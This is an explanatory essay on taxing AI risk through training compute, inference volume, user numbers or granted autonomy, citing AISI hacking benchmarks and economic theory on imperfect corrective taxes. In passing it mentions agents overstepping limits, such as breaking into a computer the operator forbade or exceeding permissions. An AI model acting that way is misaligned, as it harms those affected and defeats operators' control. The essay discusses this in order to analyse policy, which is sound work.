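# Taxing AI risk at deployment: inference volume, users and granted autonomy as tax bases

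## What a tax on AI risk charges, and where it can attach

A tax on AI risk is a proposed charge on the companies that build AI systems, or on the people and businesses that use them, meant to make them pay for the dangers they create for others. Most AI taxes now under discussion have a different aim. A guide for businesses in the National Law Review treats taxes on robots, AI usage and computing power mainly as responses to lost jobs and shrinking income-tax receipts. The bills now before the US Congress have similar aims. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill that would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts.

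A tax on risk would need much of the same machinery. A tax office can't bill for risk directly, so it would have to tax something it can count, such as chips, electricity, calculations, text produced or customers served.

### External costs and corrective taxes

An external cost is one that an activity imposes on people outside the transaction, who get no compensation and whose loss the price does not include. In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou argued for taxing such costs, with industrial smoke as one of his examples (Faivre and Cen, 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*).

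Suppose a workshop next to a row of houses burns coal that costs it $10 a sack, and the soot from each sack costs the neighbours another $4 in washing and repainting. The workshop will burn any sack that earns it more than $10, although the full cost is $14. If it has to pay a tax of $4 a sack, it will burn only the sacks that earn more than $14. Economists call this a corrective tax, or a Pigouvian tax. It bans nothing, and to set it the tax office has to know how much the soot from each sack costs the neighbours, but not how to run a workshop.

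When harm is only possible, the tax should equal the marginal expected harm, which is the extra harm to others from one more unit of the activity, weighted by its probability. If one more unit adds a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 billion loss to strangers, the right charge is $1,000. For AI, nobody has reliable numbers to use in this calculation.

Anyone who designs a tax has to settle four things. One is the tax base, the quantity on which the government charges the tax. In the example, the base is sacks of coal. Soot would be a better base, but nobody can measure all of it, so the sacks serve as a proxy, a measurable quantity that the government taxes in place of a harm it cannot measure. A workshop that fits a filter to its chimney pays as much per sack as one that does not, so the tax gives workshops no reason to buy filters. How much this matters depends on how closely the proxy and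 the harm move together, and economists have a formula for it. Faivre and Cen add two practical tests. Officials must be able to verify the base from records, and the taxpayer must still be able to reduce it, since otherwise the tax cannot change what anyone does.

The taxpayer is the party that the law makes liable. Someone else may hand over the money, as a shop does with sales tax, and a third party may bear the cost once prices adjust. A corrective tax can still work when companies pass it on to their customers, because the higher price reduces demand for the harmful product.

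The rate can be a fixed sum per unit or a percentage of the price (an ad valorem tax). In a corrective tax, it should roughly equal the harm that one more unit does. A government might also exempt companies whose models fall below a certain size, or give a credit to those whose systems do well on safety tests. Each exemption or credit lets the government target the tax more precisely, but also gives companies another rule to game.

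### The harms in question

Faivre and Cen list eight kinds of external cost from AI:

- pressure on local electricity and water supplies
- the replacement of workers
- emissions and electronic waste
- misinformation
- bias and discrimination
- loss of privacy
- cyberattacks and other malicious automation
- catastrophic risk from the most advanced models

A tax on electricity might suit the first of these quite well, since utilities already meter it. Misuse and loss of control fall under the last two, which are much harder to tax.

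Misuse is harm that a person causes deliberately with the help of an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, includes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons in this category. At the time of the report, criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. The evidence on weapons was less direct. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

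Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the term more narrowly, as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that systems at the time could not do this. The broader definition also covers smaller incidents, such as an agent breaking into a computer its operator told it to leave alone.

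In both cases, people who were not part of the deal bear most of the costs. A developer sells access to a model, a customer pays for it, and both expect to gain. If the customer then uses the model to encrypt a hospital's records for ransom, the hospital is harmed by a sale it had no say in. Catastrophic risk extends to whole societies and future generations, and Faivre and Cen point out that the public pays for precautions even if the catastrophe never comes.

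Not all of the damage is external, though. An agent that wipes its own operator's files mainly hurts the operator, who already has reason to be careful, so a corrective tax should exclude that loss. Courts can also make the responsible companies pay for some of the damage, but only if the victim can identify them. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) argues that spreading development across many firms makes responsibility and liability harder to assign.

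Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits to address the dangers of very large models. They concede that such a tax does not price particular harms at the margin. It would raise money from the firms that gain most but give them no added reason to run their models safely. A tax meant to change behaviour has to attach to something more closely linked to the danger.

### Following one system from chip to customer

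A hypothetical online retailer uses an AI agent to answer customers and issue refunds. The agent is at the end of a long chain of companies, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) sorts most of them by role.

The AI supply chain begins with chips, which firms such as NVIDIA design and firms such as TSMC manufacture. A government could charge the seller a fixed sum per chip or a percentage of the sale price. IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* cites a similar US charge, a 15 per cent fee on sales of specific AI chips to China, though it is technically an export control. A chip tax would affect nearly every later stage of the chain, but the rate would be the same for a chip used to forecast the weather and one used to write malicious software.

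The chips go into data centres, many of which belong to cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services. The tax base could be the electricity the data centres use, with their operators as taxpayers. Virginia lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. The base could instead be purchases of computing time, with the developer as taxpayer. This would give large firms a reason to build their own data centres to avoid the tax. A government could also tax firms' use of their own machines, but it would have to charge per unit of computing time because there would be no purchase price to tax as a percentage.

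Next, a developer trains the model. The main stage runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and later stages refine the model for particular tasks. A tax could charge the developer for every calculation during training.

The developer then decides whether and how to release the model. It may keep the model on its own servers and sell access, publish the parameters as an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can run, or use the model only inside the company. The developer could be charged a one-off tax on release, but this would miss models that are only used internally.

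Suppose the developer in this example sells the retailer access to its model. Each time a shopper asks about a late parcel, the developer's servers run the model to produce a reply. Running a trained model is called inference. The developer bills the retailer by the token, the small unit of text or other data that a model reads or writes. Token taxes attach to this sale. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on inference at the point of sale, though their concern is AI's economic effects rather than catastrophe. The developer could collect such a tax from the retailer and pass it to the government.

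The retailer comes last, and decides how many shoppers can reach the agent and whether the agent may issue a refund without approval. A tax could charge the retailer for either, and could in principle charge the shoppers too, much as a sales tax does.

Companies can fill more than one role in this chain. OpenAI does research, sells access to models and runs its own chatbot, so a tax on any of those roles would reach it, but a tax on sales between them would not. Faivre and Cen ask whether a firm that adapts someone else's model should count as a developer. However lawmakers define the term, some firms will reorganise to pay less tax.

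### The case for charging training

Proposals that start from catastrophic risk have tended to pick training compute, mostly for practical reasons. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A training run on tens of thousands of processors is hard to hide and leaves records in chip purchases, power bills and cloud contracts. There are also few taxpayers to monitor. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission said that "a handful of companies" were developing the most advanced models, but added that this could change.

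Training comes before the harm, so taxing it can also influence the developer's decision about whether to build the model. Faivre and Cen think charges early in the chain make most sense where harm is hard to reverse, such as when advanced models are available without restrictions or safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, wants the charge to rise faster than the size of the training run, because he considers the largest runs the most dangerous and wants people to use smaller models for everyday work.

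European law already uses training compute to decide which models face stricter rules, though not to tax them. Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and class it as a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, also lets the Commission put a model in that class by decision. A recital to the Act, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says the threshold should change over time. Training compute is therefore a rough guide to what a model can do, and an even rougher guide to the harm people do with it.

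A comment on *Data Taxation*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a flat charge per FLOP ignores the order in which companies train models. The first company to train a new generation of model adds more risk than the companies that later match it. A flat tax on fuel works because a thousand motorists do roughly a thousand times the harm of one. The objection seems right for the danger of advancing the technology, but it is less convincing for misuse, because each additional careless provider gives attackers another option.

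In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht objects that computing may have external benefits, since experience in making chips and training models lowers costs for everyone who comes later. If he is right, the correct tax rate is lower and could even be negative. His objection is more about the rate than about whether compute is a good measure of danger.

For a tax on risk, the more serious weakness is that the bill is fixed once training ends. At an illustrative $1 per 10^19 FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs the developer $10 million in tax. The developer owes the same amount whether the model has a hundred users or a hundred million, and whether or not it monitors for abuse. Developers can also get better results from a finished model by spending more computation on each task (inference scaling), which a training tax doesn't cover. The tax also charges little for distillation, in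 which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

### The case for charging deployment

An unused trained model may push rivals to hurry, but misuse or loss of control usually requires somebody to run it. Whether running it is dangerous depends on who has access, what they ask for and what the model can read or change. The skill that lets it repair a company's software also helps an attacker write malicious code, and the training compute is identical in both cases.

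*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that developers know their models' limitations but not how others will use them, that deployers adapt models for the settings where harm occurs, and that users understand their own purposes best. A charge on deployment would fall on people who can still narrow access or keep a human in the loop, and give them a reason to do so. But some could do little in response, since deployers are often smaller and less technically able than developers and may not know how a model tends to fail.

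Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on tokens or paid access also misses model development and encourages firms to find computing that isn't metered. Open-weight models make this easy because people can run them on their own machines and the developer cannot recall them.

Even where metering works, policymakers have to decide what to count. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, which is about revenue and the pace of adoption, notes that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike. A similar objection applies to catastrophic risk, since the tax also falls on safe and dangerous uses alike. Tokens are only one possible tax base, and three bases look like serious candidates.

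| Tax base | What the tax office would count | Likely taxpayer | Why it might follow risk | Where it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference volume | Tokens, or the computation spent running models | Model provider or host | More running means more chances for harm | A dangerous request can be short |
| Number of users | People or accounts with access | Provider or deploying business | A larger public probably includes more attackers | One user can do far more damage than another |
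| Granted autonomy | The tools, credentials, spending limits and running time an agent may use without human approval | Deploying business | People have less chance to step in before damage occurs | An agent may exceed its permissions |

These bases can rank the same activities differently. For example, one model might have three customers. A retailer's agent uses 50 million tokens a day to serve 100,000 shoppers and can refund at most $20. A lone criminal uses 20,000 tokens to write a program that locks hospital computers. A bank gives an agent administrator passwords and lets it work overnight on the payment system, where it uses two million tokens and two employees are in charge of it. A tax on tokens or users charges the criminal almost nothing and the retailer most, though few people would call the retailer the most dangerous of the three. A tax on granted autonomy charges the bank most,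 and may still miss the criminal, who needed only text. Designing a corrective tax requires knowing which of these quantities, if any, rises with the expected harm to outsiders and falls when somebody makes the system safer.

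## How inference scaling moves risk from training to deployment

A training tax misses inference scaling, the use of extra computation on each task when a model runs. If a model can do a dangerous task only with a lot of this computation, some of the danger comes from a user's choice, made long after the developer has paid the tax.

### What extra computation buys

The simplest way to use more compute at inference is to let the model write more before it answers. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in a long chain of intermediate text, where they can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimates the effect from a chart that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from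 roughly 20 per cent to 80 per cent, or about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Scores for several other models and benchmarks rose at similar rates, though some levelled off sooner.

A user can also run the model many times and keep the best result. If one attempt in twenty succeeds and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that lacks the necessary idea on one attempt tends to lack it on the others. On *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 hard mathematics problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across the two. The user also needs a way to identify the successful attempt. A program can check a formal proof or confirm that a stolen password works, but there is no equally easy test for a good essay.

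Tools such as web search and code execution let models use extra computation to gather evidence. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well models judge scientific work, found that giving the same models tools raised accuracy on one family of questions from near zero to about two-thirds. Most models also improved a lot when the limit on an agent's messages rose from 15 to 50. But tools make the computation harder to measure. As *Timely Machine* (2026) points out, an agent that waits for tools no longer has a running time proportional to the tokens it generates, and a program it launches may do hours of calculation that never appear as tokens.

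Finally, a user can run several agents in parallel, each working on a different part of a job or trying a different approach to the same part. There is less evidence that this improves results. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a test on unsolved mathematics problems, Adamczewski and Bloom let their agent delegate work to subagents, but they note that the same setup had done no better than a basic agent on an earlier benchmark. Parallel agents do save time, which could matter to an attacker who has to finish before anyone notices.

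### One model, a range of capabilities

The most direct evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and most of it concerns hacking. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and the security firm Irregular gave models much larger budgets than evaluators usually allow, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's case. A compaction tool condensed the record of earlier work so that models could continue when the full record no longer fitted in memory. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8 per cent of the tasks. Runs at the 50 million token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so many criminals could afford one.

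A follow-up study, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measured how long a hacking task could be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate fell below 80 per cent. One recent model could manage tasks of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and, with no further training, about four hours with 50 million. For the best models, the estimate rose from about two hours to 14. AISI also built a simulated network attack called "The Last Ones", which it thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

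It is also unclear where the gains from more inference stop. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, and found that performance did not plateau as the inference budget grew. AISI later found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, though AISI cautions that its simulated networks are easier targets than real ones.

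The Erdős test had a similar result in mathematics, at a higher cost. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that nobody had solved by August 2026. Five AI models each had one attempt at every problem, and each attempt ended when the model produced a formal proof or disproof that a computer could verify, spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 and one for $247, and the other four solved none.

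Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved five of the 68 problems across all its attempts. Four of the successful runs cost more than $300 each, including one that cost $1,384 and lasted 84 hours. The five solutions took over $220,000 of computation, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that the extra attempts are not a benchmark score, since budgets and setups varied. Astra still solved problems on a larger budget that it had missed on a smaller one, though spending about eleven times as much produced only three more solutions.

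A training figure such as 10^26 FLOP is consistent with a range of capabilities, depending on the user's inference budget and the task. On a healthcare benchmark, AISI found that every model levelled off within its usual budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that extra inference spending raised success on an offensive security benchmark but brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive one, which involved investigating attacks. If this were generally true, a tax on inference would burden attackers more than defenders, which would be an argument for the tax, but one benchmark of each kind is limited evidence. AISI suspects that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, and an attacker can usually tell quickly whether a break-in worked.

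### Ord's argument about thresholds

In early 2025, Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that all this undermines rules based on training compute. Such rules assume that a line at, say, 10^25 FLOP separates the few models that might be dangerous from the many that are not. Drawing on earlier estimates, he says that ten times more inference often improves performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training, the main stage of training. His rule of thumb, in powers of ten, is:

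effective scale = pre-training scale + 0.7 × increase in inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is well below the European threshold. With 10,000 times more inference (four powers of ten), its effective scale is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it would perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. Few people could afford that much inference for every query, but someone could afford it for a handful of important tasks. At the illustrative rate of $1 per 10^19 FLOP used earlier, a training tax would be $100,000 on the smaller model and $100 million on the larger one, even when both could do the same dangerous job.

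Regulators could count run-time computation towards the threshold, but whether a model crossed it would then depend on how people used the model. Ord objects that the existing rules aim "to regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". This is a serious problem for a law that has to classify a model before release, but less serious for a tax, which can charge for use as it happens, much as fuel duty does.

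GPT-5 is a partial real-world example. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that new methods of post-training, the refinement after pre-training, let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its rough figures, $2 million of the new post-training on top of $20 million of pre-training could match a model with $200 million of pre-training. OpenAI faced strong competition and lacked the time and data to apply these methods to a larger model, so it applied them to a smaller one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that chips were scarce and that OpenAI needed them to serve customers. Under a tax on the final training run, OpenAI would probably have paid less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. OpenAI's total computing for research, including experiments,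 probably still rose.

Ord later softened the argument. In the revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he writes that inference scaling "complicates" training thresholds but that governments need not abandon them. Models with a lot of training also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with the most training. He adds that huge running costs would still face a thief who steals a model to run a business, but not one who wants a few answers about biological weapons. Inference scaling increases the number of models that could supply those answers.

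Inference scaling can also reduce some risks. If each task takes 100 times more computation, the same chips can work on only 1 per cent as many tasks at once. Ord expects this to reduce the immediate impact of a powerful new model, and it would also limit how many copies could misbehave at once.

### A trillion tokens, spent two ways

It's tempting to conclude that if capability depends on run-time computation, governments should tax all of it. The algebra in Ord's appendix helps to show what is missing. He approximates the computation a model uses over its lifetime as:

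C ≈ ND + C_post-training + dNI

Here N is the number of parameters in the model, D the number of tokens it trains on, d the number of times people use it, and I the number of tokens it generates each time. A tax on total inference depends on d × I, but the model's capability on a particular task depends on I and not on d.

Suppose two groups of customers use the same model, each token takes the same amount of computation, and the tax is $1 per million tokens. One group has a billion short chats and the other runs a thousand long tasks. The human times below use AISI's rough scale, on which an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work.

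| | Short chats | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks (d) | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Tokens per task (I) | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| Comparable human work per task | Under a minute or so | About a week |
| Tax per task | $0.001 | $1,000 |
| Total tokens | 10^12 | 10^12 |
| Total tax | $1 million | $1 million |

Computation per task differs by a factor of a million, but each group pays the same total. A billion tokens is a large but plausible amount for one task. AISI mentions a recent model that used up to that many to rebuild an existing program, which would have taken a human engineer weeks.

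The tax charges a long task as much as a million chats, which would be right if expected harm rose in proportion to tokens. For some attacks, expected harm rises faster. No number of separate 1,000-token chats would complete a run of "The Last Ones", so for an attack like that, all the risk comes from long tasks.

For easier attacks, however, spreading computation across many targets can do more damage than concentrating it on one. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent of the time with 50 million. An attacker with 50 million tokens could use them all on one target and expect 0.3 break-ins, or try 25 targets with 2 million each and expect 1.25. If the targets are equally valuable, the second plan does more damage with far less computation per task. Many long tasks are also harmless, such as an 84-hour attempt to disprove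 a conjecture about sets of numbers.

The evidence for inference scaling is therefore a reason to monitor computation per task, but only a weak reason to tax total volume. A government could charge a higher rate per token on long tasks, but it would first have to define a task. A user who wants a thousand parallel attempts can spread them over many accounts, where they look like separate small jobs. One long job is harder to split, but compaction tools already let an agent continue from a condensed record of its earlier work, and a user could carry a similar record from one session to the next.

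### When the inference happens inside training

Developers use extra inference to produce training material as well as to complete users' tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at problems, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Developers can also generate proofs, programs or essays with a compute-intensive setup, keep the best, and train another model on them.

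The second model can then reach similar results with less computation. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. At each stage, the system searched through thousands of possible continuations to find better moves than its network would have picked on its own, and training then taught the network to pick such moves directly. By the end, its rating on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The lower rating is still about the level of a human professional. Because the developer had run the searches once, during training, the finished network could play well with almost no search.

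In his October 2025 version, Ord noted that nobody had yet seen a laboratory make this full cycle work for language models, and he took that as a reason for doubt. If it does work, the tax base moves back to training. A token tax on sales would collect nothing while the developer generated the training data, and only a little from each customer later, because the finished model would need few tokens. A training tax would do better if the law defined training to include generating data. Ord says that inference used to generate training data already counts towards the European AI Act's compute threshold, although the duties begin only when the developer puts the model on the European market.

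Even a broad definition leaves open a question that Epoch AI raises. If a large model writes the training data for a smaller one, should the smaller model's total include the computation that trained the large one? If it does, a developer that makes ten small models from one large one could pay tax on the large one's training eleven times. If it doesn't, the small models' totals will leave out much of the computation behind them. The same output can also count as both inference and training data, since a developer might sell it to a customer and later train on it.

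Nobody knows how future spending will divide between training and deployment. Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from 100 times more inference. He thinks companies could afford such increases only because they started from a very low base. Judging from an xAI chart, Grok 4 had by July 2025 used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply the whole training bill by 5.5, so Ord expects most further gains to come from longer reasoning at deployment.

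Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate rests on slopes from a few data points, and that better algorithms can change those slopes. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale, one method's gains were more than twice as steep as another's. A tax law written for Ord's forecast would put most of its charge on deployment, and would miss much of the activity if training methods improved quickly.

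### What training still determines

Extra inference can only work with what a model has already learned. On the Erdős problems, the four other models had the same $300 per problem as Astra and solved none. Epoch AI also recorded 172 completed attempts by Astra at 56 of the remaining problems, and all failed. Other systems have since solved more of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), its running record of the test, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a large release of proofs from OpenAI. Better models, more computation per problem or both could explain the increase.

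In AISI's hacking tests, newer models also gained more from a larger inference budget than older ones did. Ord attributes much of that ability to training with reinforcement learning, which let an early Anthropic reasoning model make productive use of chains of thought about 30 times longer than before. A flat tax per token charges the same for a million tokens from a model that can't make good use of them as for a million from a model that can use them to break into a network.

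The cost of a given capability also falls fast. Epoch AI estimates that it falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year, as small models learn to imitate large ones, models reason more concisely, and chips and software improve. It cautions that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models that imitate large ones, and that the decline could slow. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the price of a given benchmark result has fallen remarkably quickly, although much of the progress at the frontier came from more expensive models.

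A tax on inference would shrink as the cost of a task fell. On one set of hard mathematics problems, scoring about 27 per cent took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million in December. Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell less sharply, by about threefold, because the newer model's tokens were more expensive. The tax on reaching that score would therefore have fallen by almost nine-tenths in eight months if it were a fixed amount per token, and by about two-thirds if it were a percentage of the price. Unless officials kept raising the rate, a tax that discouraged a dangerous task when only a few rich users could attempt it would be trivial by the time thousands of people could.

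## How closely a tax base must follow the harm

A tax per token would charge the same for tokens that do very different amounts of harm, even if officials updated the rate every month. Ideally, each use of a model would be taxed at its own rate, equal to its marginal expected harm. The tax might be a tiny fraction of a cent on a question about a late parcel and thousands of dollars on a session that helps someone break into a hospital's network. No tax office can reliably tell the two apart, so one rate has to cover both. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for roads, alcohol and fuel, and much of what they found also applies to taxes on tokens, users and granted autonomy.

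### The best single rate

Peter Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, asked what to charge when everyone faces the same price but some users do more harm per unit than others. Struyven (2012), in *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, derives Diamond's answer for economics students at MIT.

Suppose the tax is already t dollars per unit and the government raises it slightly. User i does h_i dollars of harm to others per unit, and cuts use by s_i units for each extra dollar of tax. The first units to go are those the user only just thought worth buying, so they were worth about the price plus t. If the price covers the cost of production, society loses t dollars of value with each unit and avoids h_i dollars of harm. Raising the tax is worthwhile as long as Σ s_i(h_i − t) is positive, and the best rate is the one at which that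 sum reaches zero:

t* = Σ(h_i · s_i) / Σ(s_i)

This is an average of the harms, weighted by how much each user responds to the tax. A user who would never cut back has no weight, however much harm they do.

The table applies the formula to an invented case with two groups, one doing $1 of harm per unit and the other $100.

| Units the $1 group cuts per dollar of tax | Units the $100 group cuts per dollar of tax | Best single rate |
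|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | $90.10 |
| 5 | 5 | $50.50 |
| 9 | 1 | $10.90 |
| 9 | 0 | $1.00 |

At $10.90, the nearly harmless group pays almost 11 times what its use costs other people, and the harmful group pays about a ninth of what its use costs them. Nine of every ten units that the tax removes come from the nearly harmless group. If demand falls in a straight line as the tax rises, the single rate achieves only about 12 per cent of the gain from charging each group for its own harm. In the last row, $1 is the best rate because a higher one would deter more of the nearly harmless use without preventing any of the serious harm.

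Alcohol taxes have a similar problem. According to the British Academy's *Designing alcohol taxes* (2017), frequent binge drinkers make up 7 per cent of the US population but account for around 75 per cent of the costs of excessive drinking. In the British research it summarises, a 1 per cent rise in all alcohol prices led light-drinking households to buy over 2 per cent less alcohol, but the heaviest-drinking households to buy only 0.7 per cent less. However, the formula counts units rather than percentages, so heavy drinkers still have a lot of weight in it. A household that buys 35 portions per adult a week and cuts back by 0.7 per cent gives up about a quarter of a portion per adult, more than a household that buys seven portions and cuts back by 2 per cent.

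Attackers who use AI may not respond much to a token tax. The lone criminal in the earlier example needed only 20,000 tokens, so even halving his use would be a tiny reduction compared with a retailer's 50 million tokens a day. He also has little reason to cut back. AISI's hacking attempts cost about $10 each on average, so a tax that doubled the price would add $10, which is trivial compared with a ransom. Some misuse probably responds to price, such as mass-produced scams that earn a fraction of a cent per message. But if the most dangerous users are also the least sensitive to price, the best flat token tax could be close to the harm per token from ordinary customers, which may be almost zero.

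Charging different rates for different products can improve on a single rate. Griffith, O'Connell and Smith (2019), in *Tax design in the alcohol market*, found that this helps when heavy drinkers prefer different drinks from other people, and helps more when the harm is concentrated among heavy drinkers. An AI tax could similarly charge more for the kinds of access that attackers favour, if officials knew what those were. A rate that rises with consumption is less promising. Kang (2024), in *Optimal Indirect Regulation of Externalities*, shows that varying the rate with the amount consumed helps only to the extent that consumption predicts harm per unit. Under such a tax on AI use, a short criminal request would fall in the lowest band.

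Kang also shows that a cap or a ban can work better than any tax if the people who value a product most also do the most harm with it. His example is guns, where a price high enough to deter the most dangerous buyers would deter everyone else first. A similar argument might support licensing for a few AI services, such as agents that search for weaknesses in other people's networks.

Diamond's formula assumes that one person's use doesn't affect another's demand. On a crowded road it does, and he found that the charge should be lower when the most harmful users care little about price but a lot about congestion. Struyven gives a two-driver example in which the best toll is zero, because a toll would push one driver off the road and draw the other back on. When a chip shortage forces AI providers to ration access, a tax that drove out ordinary customers could likewise free capacity for attackers.

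### Measuring how well a base fits

*The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to score a tax base. The method is to plot the harm each product does against the quantity the government would tax, then draw the straight line that best fits the points. R², which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in harm that the line accounts for. Under certain conditions, it is also the share of the possible welfare gain that a tax on that quantity achieves.

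The gain is the improvement over charging every product the same amount, equal to the average harm. A base with an R² of zero could therefore still support a useful tax, because a flat charge reduces an activity that does harm on average, but the base wouldn't help the government set higher charges for more harmful products.

Jacobsen and colleagues' tests on cars show how much the choice of base can matter. Fuel-economy rules treat two models with the same rating alike, even if one typically lasts many more miles and so emits more carbon over its life. Regressing lifetime emissions on the rating gives an R² of 0.29, so the rules achieve only about 29 per cent of the possible gain. Another test compared an outdated laboratory measure of fuel economy with its more accurate replacement. The R² was above 0.97, so a regulator who corrected for the old measure's average bias would lose very little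 by using it. An imprecise base can still work well unless it leaves out a major cause of the harm. Knittel and Sandler (2018) found in *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* that even the best uniform petrol tax addresses less than a third of the welfare loss from car pollution.

For AI, each point on the plot could be one business's use of an agent for a month. Suppose the correlation between the number of tokens and the expected harm across these deployments is 0.5. R² is the square of the correlation, so a token tax would capture a quarter of the gain over a flat monthly fee per deployment. Analysts could run the same regression on the number of users or the agent's permissions to see which base has the highest R². They could also combine two bases to see how much the second one adds.

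The result depends on several conditions:

- Each product does a fixed amount of harm per unit, whatever the tax.
- Demand responds in a straight line over the relevant range of prices.
- The error in the tax on a product, meaning the gap between the tax and the harm, is unrelated to how strongly buyers respond to its price.
- Pairs of products that are close substitutes do not tend to have similar errors.
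- The market is competitive, with no other market failure, and companies do not redesign, launch or withdraw products because of the tax.

AI probably violates most of these assumptions. Harm per token varies because providers can add or remove safeguards, and because a user who puts many tokens into one task can do things that the same tokens could not do separately. The straight-line assumption is reasonable for small taxes, but not for a use whose true cost is so high that nobody would pay it.

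The third condition would fail if attackers were indifferent to price. Jacobsen and colleagues' remedy is to weight each product by its price response, as Diamond's formula does, but this requires measuring those responses first. Substitution could bias R² in either direction. R² overstates how well a token tax works if people switch mainly between services that use similar numbers of tokens, and understates it if they switch mainly between services that the tax misprices by similar amounts.

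Market power is another problem, since only a few companies sell the most capable models. *Optimal Sin Taxation and Market Power* (O'Connell and Smith, 2024), a study of sugary drinks, found that the best tax rate is lower when companies charge more than cost, because high prices already discourage consumption. The same would apply to AI companies that charge well above their running costs.

The biggest obstacle is getting reliable data on harm. Random errors in the harm estimates make R² too low, and analysts can correct for this only if they know roughly how large the errors are. For fraud or minor hacking, insurers and police might eventually have enough cases for a rough regression. For catastrophes that have never happened, the harm figures would all be forecasts, and one deployment with a forecast loss of $100 billion could determine the result.

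### Less use, safer use or a different supplier

A company can respond to a tax by doing less of the taxed activity, making each unit safer, or switching to a form of the activity that the tax doesn't cover. R² accounts for only the first response, but the other two may matter more for AI.

Suppose a million tokens from a model cause $4 of expected harm, and a monitoring system that costs $1 per million tokens would reduce this to $1. Installing it saves society $2 per million tokens. Under a flat tax of $4 per million tokens, the provider owes the same tax with or without the system, so it saves $1 by not installing it. If the tax falls to $1 for providers with working monitoring, installing the system cuts the provider's total cost from $4 to $2. A tax on volume rewards safer use only if the rate depends on safeguards, so somebody has to inspect them.

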